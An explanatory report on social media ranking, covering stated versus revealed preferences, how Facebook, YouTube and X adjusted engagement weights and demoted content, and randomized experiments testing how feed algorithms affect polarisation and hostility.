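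Users could give only three answers, so many tweets had equal scores. When Milli and colleagues broke these ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer increased people's exposure to their own side. The tie-break relies on a judgement about which posts are better for public debate, but applies it only where users had expressed no preference between two tweets.

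Milli and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. One possible reason for the difference is that many people see a preference for their own race as a bias they would like to overcome, but choose their political loyalties deliberately.

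A smaller study found no narrowing even in politics. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and engage with whatever caught their attention. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones.

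In interviews, participants chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. They mostly put trustworthy sources at the top. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random selections from the same posts did. They were still about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, and one participant deliberately put Fox News next to CNN.

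This is weak evidence that people would choose a varied feed for themselves. The researchers had picked the 15 posts to include both sides, so most selections would have been fairly mixed. They had also excluded four people who showed no gap between their coins and their behaviour, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Participants counted as having a gap if they engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of content no more than one coin. That is a loose test, because one coin is only slightly less than the 1.25 each post would get if ten coins were divided evenly among eight posts.

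The two studies also used different questions. Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see on their own timeline, while Kim and colleagues asked them to design a good feed for someone else. The second question encourages people to think about fairness, and a person may sincerely recommend balanced news to an 18-year-old without wanting it themselves. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around people's values could create echo chambers, though he also speculated that many people care about seeing diverse content. Neither study can settle this, because neither gave people their own feed to use for several months.

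### The trouble with asking

A general weakness of stated preferences is that they depend on the question asked. "Do you want to see this?", "Was this worth your time?" and "Should people see this?" may produce three different rankings of the same posts. Whoever writes the survey therefore influences the result, just as whoever sets the weights influences an engagement ranking.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good, to a researcher or to themselves. Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce this effect. Participants did not have to defend their own habits, but they may have found it even easier to recommend serious news because they didn't have to read it themselves.

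There is good evidence that people pick worthy material and then put it off. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) analysed records from an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept films they felt they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than films they wanted to watch. A platform that asked these customers what to send would have sent some documentaries that they left unwatched for weeks.

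*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that about 75% of shares came from people who had not clicked on the link first. A share counts as engagement, but it also resembles a survey answer because it shows other people what the sharer stands for. The distinction between revealed and stated preferences is therefore less sharp than the terms imply.

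Users' stated preferences may be hard to act on even when they are sincere. Two of Kim and colleagues' participants wanted educational and trustworthy feeds but knew too little about American politics or news outlets to recognise these qualities in a list of headlines. They ended up choosing the same attention-grabbing posts that an engagement ranking would. In such cases, a platform would need some independent measure of reliability to give people what they asked for.

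Finally, surveys never get enough answers, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't. The predictions used to fill the gaps can also be poor. One platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and users' answers, which means the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2²). A ranking based on such predictions might do worse by users' own standards than one based on engagement, even if surveys are better evidence in principle. Combining surveys with engagement data makes more sense than replacing one with the other, and Milli and colleagues don't propose discarding engagement data either.

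### Matching the evidence to the question

Much of the disagreement about which preferences are real disappears once the question is specific. Engagement is the best evidence of what a person will do next, so a platform that wants to predict clicks has no reason to ask users. It is also decent evidence of interest when the action is deliberate, such as a like or a repost.

To learn whether people think their time was well spent, a platform has to ask them, preferably about particular items they have already seen. People asked in advance may name documentaries they never end up watching. Advance answers are therefore a poor forecast of viewing, but they are better for learning what people aspire to, which is useful if they want help changing a habit.

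Ratings of single posts can't show whether people want to use a service less, or would rather that nobody used it, because those preferences are about the service as a whole. To measure them, researchers have to offer people the relevant choice, as in the experiments with time limits and collective deactivation.

None of these methods can show whether a post is good for people other than the user. Someone may enjoy an attack on their political opponents, consider the time well spent and ask for more. Milli and colleagues' stated-preference timeline kept such tweets for this reason, and it took a further rule about hostility to remove many of them. A platform that wants to reduce them has to decide that their effect on others matters, even when its users click on them and say in surveys that they want them.

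## How have platforms overridden their own engagement metrics?

A platform can show less of something its users engage with, such as political insults, without rebuilding its recommender, because staff can intervene at several stages in the process that selects posts for display. Facebook, YouTube and X have the fullest public records of such interventions, in announcements, leaked documents and, in X's case, published code.

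### Five levers

| Lever | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change a weight | A predicted action counts for more or less than before | X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0 |
| Add a predictor trained on surveys | A model estimates how each user would answer a question, and the estimate joins the formula | YouTube predicts how many stars a viewer would give a video |
| Demote a class of content | A classifier identifies the posts, and the system lowers their scores | YouTube has demoted "borderline" videos since 2019 |
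| Cap repetition | Each further post by the same author loses part of its score | On X, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score |
| Remove candidates | A filter takes posts out of the pool, whatever their score | X added a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections |

Most of these levers leave room for engagement to win. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that X published in August 2026, reports that the third post by one author keeps 43.75% of its score, the fourth about 34%, and later ones never less than 25%. These figures fit a simple rule:

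share of score kept by an author's nth post = 25% + 75% × 0.5^(n − 1)

A prolific author can therefore still fill several places if their posts score highly enough. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, so a stranger's post needs a raw score a third higher to match one from a followed account. A filter, by contrast, removes a post regardless of its predicted engagement.

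Not every override serves users or the public. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that this doesn't mean subscribers reached two to four times as many people, because a score affects reach only through how users respond and how the system reacts to those responses.

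### Facebook and meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive consumption of articles and videos. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company presented the change as good for users' well-being, but it also had a business reason, because users had been commenting and posting less. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described both motives in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, a Wall Street Journal article that drew on leaked internal documents.

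According to the documents, Facebook gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without comment 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people involved were. Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes earns 100 points, while one with ten likes and four substantial comments earns 130, whether the comments are friendly or abusive. Facebook had chosen to value conversation over time spent on the site, but it measured conversation by counting comments and reshares, which are also forms of engagement.

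Facebook's researchers later reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Publishers and political parties told the company that they were adapting to the new ranking by becoming more negative. A spokesperson replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. That is surely right, but the researchers' claim was narrower and concerned what the formula rewarded. Journalists saw only a selection of documents, not the full experimental record, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

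Facebook had introduced "meaningful social interactions" to restrain one kind of engagement, but the change was hard to reverse because the objective had also become a measure of the company's success. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using a prediction of later reshares to rank posts about health and politics. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this to other subjects if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

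Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"*, report that Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Staff had feared that this would reduce activity on Facebook, but it did not, and users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content.

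Facebook surveyed users on whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained a model to predict the answers, and demoted posts that the model predicted people would call bad. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the first version made such posts less visible but also made users open the app less often. The company then adopted a weaker demotion that did not reduce visits.

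In 2021 Facebook began to show less political content, a policy it has since reversed, after users complained that there was too much of it. It also gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. In *Facebook Wanted Out of Politics. It Was Messier Than Anyone Expected*, Horwitz, Hagey and Glazer (2023) report that high-quality news publishers lost more views than outlets users trusted less, complaints about misinformation rose, and users did not like the result. One reason may be that demoting a whole subject penalises careful reporting along with inflammatory posts, while people who say they want less politics may only want fewer inflammatory posts.

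Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed the policy in January 2025. It said it would rank political posts from accounts a person follows more like other posts, using signals such as likes and views, and would recommend more political content to people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. The 2018 point values are no longer in use, but engagement again helps determine how much political content each Facebook user sees.

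### YouTube's three objectives

YouTube once ranked videos largely by how likely people were to click on them, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Views immediately fell by 20%, as Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). The company accepted the loss because it believed time spent on a video was better evidence of its value than a click.

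People also spend time on videos they later regret watching, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars as "valued watch time", and trains a model to predict how viewers who were not asked would rate a video. Suppose a viewer would watch one video for ten minutes and has a 30% chance of rating it highly, and would watch another for five minutes with an 80% chance. The first video ranks higher on watch time, by 10 minutes to 5, but the second ranks higher on expected valued watch time, by 4 minutes to 3. The new objective still includes watch time, so it corrects the engagement metric rather than replacing it.

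In January 2019 YouTube also began to demote what it called borderline content, meaning videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples included false miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. Human evaluators judged a sample of videos, and YouTube used their judgements to train a classifier that it could apply to the rest. Demoted videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them through searches and subscriptions.

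By the end of that year, YouTube reported that the time Americans spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. YouTube had both defined borderline content and chosen the measure, so outside checks of this result matter.

*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) examined about eight million recommendations collected over 15 months, starting from popular news and information channels. The researchers used a classifier to identify conspiracy videos. Recommendations of these videos fell by about 70% by May 2019, then partly recovered, ending about 40% below their earlier level. The researchers collected the data without logging in, so the figures reflect YouTube's default recommendations, not those a viewer with a long history of conspiracy videos would have seen.

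Demotion on one site can also affect what people share elsewhere. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain and colleagues, 2021) examined links on Twitter and Reddit in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had demonstrably stopped recommending declined on both sites. But sharing of a broader set of videos from conspiracy-oriented channels did not change significantly on Twitter and increased on Reddit. These results suggest that the policy reduced sharing of the videos the classifier caught, but that their makers kept an audience.

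Demoting content does not necessarily reduce engagement in the long run. Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is YouTube's account of its own experiment, but it is consistent with the idea that some material attracts attention while making the whole service less appealing.

All of these figures predate the rise of short videos to a large part of YouTube, so the 70% is not a current result. The company has since loosened a related control. In September 2025, YouTube's owner, Alphabet, told the US Congress that it would offer a way back to creators it had banned under COVID-19 and election rules that it no longer applied. This widens the pool of candidates for recommendation, but it is unclear how prominently the recommender will place them.

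### What X has published

Of the three companies, only X has weights that the public can read directly, and it revised the 2023 weights soon after publishing them. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early reading, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the revised weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In the version that lasted, a reply therefore counts as much as 27 likes, not 27 retweets.

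Later releases contained more code but at first included less information about the weights. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the company's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code. They traced each decision in the finished timeline back to its source and found 13 dead ends, where the working system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, another reading of the older code, shows a weight that staff could change without releasing new code, with a placeholder value of 0 and a permitted range from −10,000 to 10,000.

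In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the new algorithm within a week and update it every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). The description X released that month gave the formula without the values of its weights. It also stated that the company had eliminated every hand-engineered feature and most heuristics, leaving a neural network to learn what is relevant. On 13 August X added a file with the working weights, according to a Russian news report, Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like", 2026). The August code shows that people still decide a lot by hand.

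| Predicted action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| Copying the link | not in the formula | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, in one prediction with blocks and mutes | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* rejects a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 ÷ 0.5), because these weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the ranking at all.

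X has also begun to reward passive attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute commentary praised the 2023 formula for leaving out how long a viewer would pause on a post, since people may stare at material they would never choose to share. In the August 2026 formula, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty.

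Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that a platform runs the code it publishes, so publication has limits even when it includes the weights.

### Two posts under the old and new weights

In an invented example of what the lower reply weight can do, Post A is argumentative and gets few likes but relatively many replies, while Post B is pleasant and gets many likes. The calculation uses only three of the formula's terms and applies the 2023 weight for all negative feedback to "not interested" alone.

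| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "not interested" | 0.003 | 0.0005 |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.010 + 0.540 − 0.222 = 0.33 | 0.100 + 0.135 − 0.037 = 0.20 |
| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.010 + 0.200 − 0.130 = 0.08 | 0.100 + 0.050 − 0.022 = 0.13 |

The same predictions put A first under the 2023 weights and B first under the August weights. The lower reply weight caused the reversal. If X had changed only the penalty, A would have won by more, 0.42 to 0.21, because the new penalty is smaller. With the August penalty, A ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 6.6.

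X has since raised the penalty for "not interested" repeatedly, from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −55.72 by early December. The ratios between weights matter more than their sizes, because multiplying every weight by the same number would leave the order of posts unchanged. The weight of a like also rose over this period, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. If a reply still weighs 5, the penalty rose from about 9 times the weight of a reply to 11 times, so it now counts more heavily against posts that provoke replies but annoy other viewers. With the December weights, B's lead over A grows to 0.16 against 0.05.

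The two posts differ far more than most posts that compete for a place. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) tested the August change on a larger scale by rebuilding the 2023 algorithm and simulating how posts from the 2024 US election would spread. The new weights barely changed the order of the posts (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.995) and did not significantly change the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility sources. About three-quarters of the 2,083 combinations of weights they tried made the gap worse.

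Li and Gao trace this to the weighted sum itself, in which enough predicted likes and retweets can always make up for a lack of replies. They propose a gate that multiplies the whole score by a number between 0 and 1:

gated score = weighted sum × gate, where the gate is low if predicted replies and quotes fall below a threshold

In the simulation, the gate reduced low-credibility sources' share of exposure by up to about 8%. It did not demote posts with misleading claims more than other posts.

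This is evidence that changing the weights may do little, but it doesn't establish what happened on X. The simulated posts draw only likes, retweets, replies and quotes, so the test leaves out the penalty for "not interested". The simulated ranker also gave the average post nearly a 50% chance of a like, far above real engagement rates. And the gate treats replies as thoughtful responses, whereas Epstein and colleagues found that people on X reply to posts that conflict with their values about as readily as to posts that match them.

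### Friendly replies and angry ones

A model that predicts only whether someone will reply does not distinguish a reply to a friend's holiday news from a furious reply to a stranger. Ragebait, which is material people post to provoke others, can therefore rank high under a formula that gives weight to replies.

In July 2026 X raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts whose author and viewer follow each other, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. In the example, this would lift post A's score from 0.08 to 0.68 if its author and the viewer followed each other. A friend's post gains little if the viewer is unlikely to reply, so the change favours expected conversation rather than friendship itself.

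News reports described the change differently. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, wrote that the adjustment shouldn't have been needed, while Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described it as a boost for users' replies in their friends' comment sections. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with accounts users did not follow. The published code most closely matches Hutchinson's description of a boost to posts, since the boost applies to original posts and excludes replies.

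The boost relies on the assumption that people who follow each other have better conversations. This is plausible, but they also quarrel, and the formula gives their quarrels four times the weight of a friendly exchange between strangers. X has not published evidence that the change reduced hostility.

In November, X added a more direct measure, a classifier that can label posts pushing people to reply, share or click. According to X's documentation, predicted replies do not count towards the score of a post with the reply label. X checks these labels when it ranks posts, but it has not published the setting that would remove the points, so outsiders can't tell whether the rule is in force. The labels are meant to identify why people are replying, which a single weight cannot do, but they make the ranking depend on how well the classifier recognises bait.

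A platform that uses negative feedback in ranking also gives power to people who complain strategically. *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that groups of Twitter accounts coordinated blocks, mutes and reports in spring 2023 to lower their targets' reputation scores. Twitter replied that the influence of such feedback on ranking was a conscious design decision.

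### Why companies change course, and why they retreat

Even companies with no interest in public debate can have a commercial reason to correct engagement ranking, because the posts that get the most clicks today may not bring users back next month. Cunningham and colleagues found that engagement ranking retains more users than a chronological feed does, but that platforms could increase retention further by adding measures of quality and answers to surveys about individual posts.

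The benefit usually arrives later than the cost. In an invented example, a change makes people open an app 2% less often, but raises the share of users who stay from one month to the next from 95% to 95.5%. Relative to the old system, total visits after m months are:

0.98 × (0.955 ÷ 0.95)^m

The change loses visits for the first three months, breaks even during the fourth, and is about 4% ahead after a year. A two-week test would show only the loss, and a team with a six-month target might abandon the change before it produced a gain.

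Facebook's notifications are also recommendations, because a system chooses what to bring to someone's attention. *Notifications: Why Less Is More* (2022), by Meta's analysts, describes an experiment that sent some people fewer but better-chosen notifications. These people used Facebook less at first, but after about a year they used it more than before. Most experiments stop much too early to find an effect like this. However, an early drop in use doesn't show that a later rise will follow, since a change that users dislike will also start with a drop.

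It is harder to base a decision on survey answers than on visits. A disappointing result may mean that the question was wrong or that the model predicted the answers badly. Cunningham and colleagues write that changes to ranking can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom move broad measures such as satisfaction or well-being enough for an ordinary test to detect. A manager may therefore have to weigh a precise estimate of lost visits against an improvement too small to measure.

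Better models may be easing this problem. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys that ask whether a short video matches the viewer's interests. Fewer than half of the videos that the company's earlier rules of thumb identified as a match really were one. Adding the survey model to the ranking raised both survey ratings and engagement. Such results make a correction easier to keep, but they come from cases where users' stated interests and the company's happen to agree. The two conflicted when Facebook demoted posts that users called bad for the world, and the company chose the version of the demotion that protected visits.

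Platforms do not always reverse a correction because of test results. Meta announced that it would recommend political content again alongside a wider loosening of its speech rules, two weeks before a change of government in the United States. Staff can reverse a change to a ranking weight as easily as they made it, sometimes in an afternoon.

### How an override changes the next training data

When a platform overrides an engagement metric, it changes what people see, and their responses then affect the next model. The people who set the weights directly control only the first of these effects.

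Suppose that a feed has 1,000 showings a day and that every post resembles either A or B from the earlier example. Under the old weights, 800 showings go to posts like A and 200 to posts like B. Under the new weights, the proportions are reversed. Users' tastes stay the same, but the expected records change:

| Recorded in 1,000 showings | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 56 | 164 |
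| Replies | 34 | 16 |
| "Not interested" | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The next model's training data contains almost three times as many likes and half as many replies. Replies fell because the company showed users fewer posts of the kind they reply to, but someone who saw only these totals might conclude that users had lost interest in conversation.

Records of "not interested" fall by 60% because the system now avoids the posts that attract them. The company wanted this, but it leaves the model with fewer examples of the response it must predict to apply the penalty. Under the rule that Milli and colleagues derived, a behaviour deserves less weight when predictions of it become noisier, so a successful penalty can slowly reduce the weight it deserves. Exploration, which here means deliberately showing some people demoted posts, would keep the estimates current but partly undo the demotion.

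A demotion can also keep affecting the feed after the platform restores the old ranking weights. If a platform demotes political posts for three years and then stops, its latest records will contain few responses to such posts from people who did not seek them out. The model will predict those people's interest badly at first, and its early mistakes will affect which political posts it gathers new data on. Creators who left or changed their subject in the meantime may not return.

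## What happened when researchers changed the ranking?

When companies test a new ranking, they mostly measure visits and time spent, and they choose which results to publish. Since 2020, academic researchers have run randomised experiments on working platforms, sometimes with a company's help, to test whether a different ranking changes people's political attitudes. Many of these researchers measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", a survey question on which people rate each side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

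### The 2020 election studies

Academics and Meta ran three experiments on consenting Facebook users between September and December 2020, around the US presidential election.

One experiment on Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where one of the lead researchers works, reported no significant change in their affective polarisation, political knowledge or views on issues.

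Another experiment removed every reshared post from some users' feeds for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news afterwards, but their opinions did not detectably change. In the remaining experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, again without changing their attitudes (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

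This is good evidence that three months without one of these features does little to reduce polarisation. It is weaker evidence about the features' effects in earlier years, when most participants were already using Facebook. For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was also compared with an unusual version of the algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that after the election Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its normal ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud.

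### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Turning off an algorithm can only undo effects that fade once it is gone. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether some effects last by studying switches both to and from the algorithmic feed. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

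Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions on policy and current events. For example, negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any political attitude. That group was three times as large, so a small sample does not explain the null result. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

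Gauthier and colleagues also collected the posts that each feed would show. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts and 3% more likely to show liberal posts. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

Users who switched the algorithm on then began to follow more conservative activists. A user who discovers an activist through the For You feed and follows her will keep seeing her posts after returning to the chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. This feedback loop runs through the list of followed accounts, so it persists when the platform stops ranking posts.

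The asymmetry may explain the null result of the chronological-feed experiment at Meta. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for measured differences, but the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer.

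### Moving hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in Science in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to choose which posts people saw more of on X. Researchers can't do this with a chronological feed or X's own algorithm. The extension intercepted each person's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model scored political posts on eight criteria, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that met at least four criteria counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

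The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with no changes to the feed for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts far down the feed, and 529 were in a test that added hostile posts matching their own politics. Each test had its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
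| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger reported while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not tailoring their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted.

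Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts and adding about a quarter more had effects of the same size. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for removing posts and 0.2 to 4.8 for adding them, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted longer.

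Engagement did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop that would worry a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. If that difference were real, it would mean about a sixth fewer likes.

### Three feeds built from scratch

A browser extension alters a feed that the platform has already ranked, but Bluesky lets outsiders run whole feeds. In a study published in Nature in 2026, William Brady and colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one, which they call "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of people who post a lot.

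Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that, compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school publication Kellogg Insight, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% presumably refers to outrage.

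People on the engagement feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. But their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly from that of people on the other feeds, and hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. An engagement ranking can therefore fill many people's feeds with material that only a few respond to.

The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what others found acceptable, though the university's two accounts conflict on the direction of the error. According to Kellogg Insight, users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, perhaps because they saw so many arguments about such posts. Both accounts describe the result as a surprise, which fits this version better.

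After the election, people on the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. This is encouraging, but Bluesky's users lean left and the experiment lasted only two months. It is also unclear how much the feed ranked posts by their content. Kellogg Insight describes it as only turning down the loudest accounts, while Northwestern University says it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

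### Ranking for agreement or accuracy

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people on different sides of a divide value. Suppose liberals and conservatives rate two posts from 1 to 5. One gets a 5 from liberals and a 1 from conservatives, and the other gets a 3 from each. Their totals are equal, but a bridging rule can score each post by its lower rating:

bridging score = the smaller of (rating by side A, rating by side B)

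The divisive post now scores 1 and the other scores 3, because one side's enthusiasm cannot offset the other side's dislike.

University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a controlled online experiment in which a Danish-led team compared this approach with several others. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short arguments about six topics. The researchers used these votes to build feeds of three posts for another 1,000 people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading. For each feed, they chose posts at random or by total engagement, approval from the reader's own side, approval from both sides, or how much the posts were likely to improve the accuracy of a group's beliefs.

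Feeds ranked by approval from the reader's own side led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs, but readers rated them as more insightful, so there is reason not to rely on users' ratings alone. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and ranking for accuracy produced more accurate factual judgements than random or engagement ranking. These results are immediate reactions to three posts, so they don't show what people would believe after a month. Ranking for accuracy also requires a way to predict which posts will bring people closer to the truth, which is easier for a factual forecast than for a dispute about religion.

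*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. According to the abstract, an engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. A bridging ranking reduced such content but made participants underestimate how common some of it was.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

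Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these experiments. It tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension sent the top posts from each platform to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the user saw them. The sample consisted of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, of whom 2,729 were in a control group with unchanged feeds. Each of the others got the same one of the five rankers on all three platforms:

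- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if a classifier found qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in them.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved items down for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that went against partisan stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
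- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed, on topics that resembled what the user already saw.

The word "bridging" covers two different ideas here. Diverse Approval scores a post by the lower of its two predicted ratings, as in the example above, though the researchers did not systematically check the language model's predictions. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names look for a constructive style of writing, whether or not both sides like the post. The version that also penalises toxicity uses this formula:

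score = average bridging quality − ½ × manipulative rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

Suppose a calm post and a furious one both contain a moving personal story and score 0.5 for bridging quality. Uprank Bridging gives them the same score. If the furious post also scores 0.6 for manipulative rhetoric and 0.4 for toxicity, its score under the other formula falls to 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, and the calm post ranks first.

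The table shows each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Attitudes and experiences are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation | Quality of experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Time on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.26 |
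| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** | −0.06 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 | **−0.30** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

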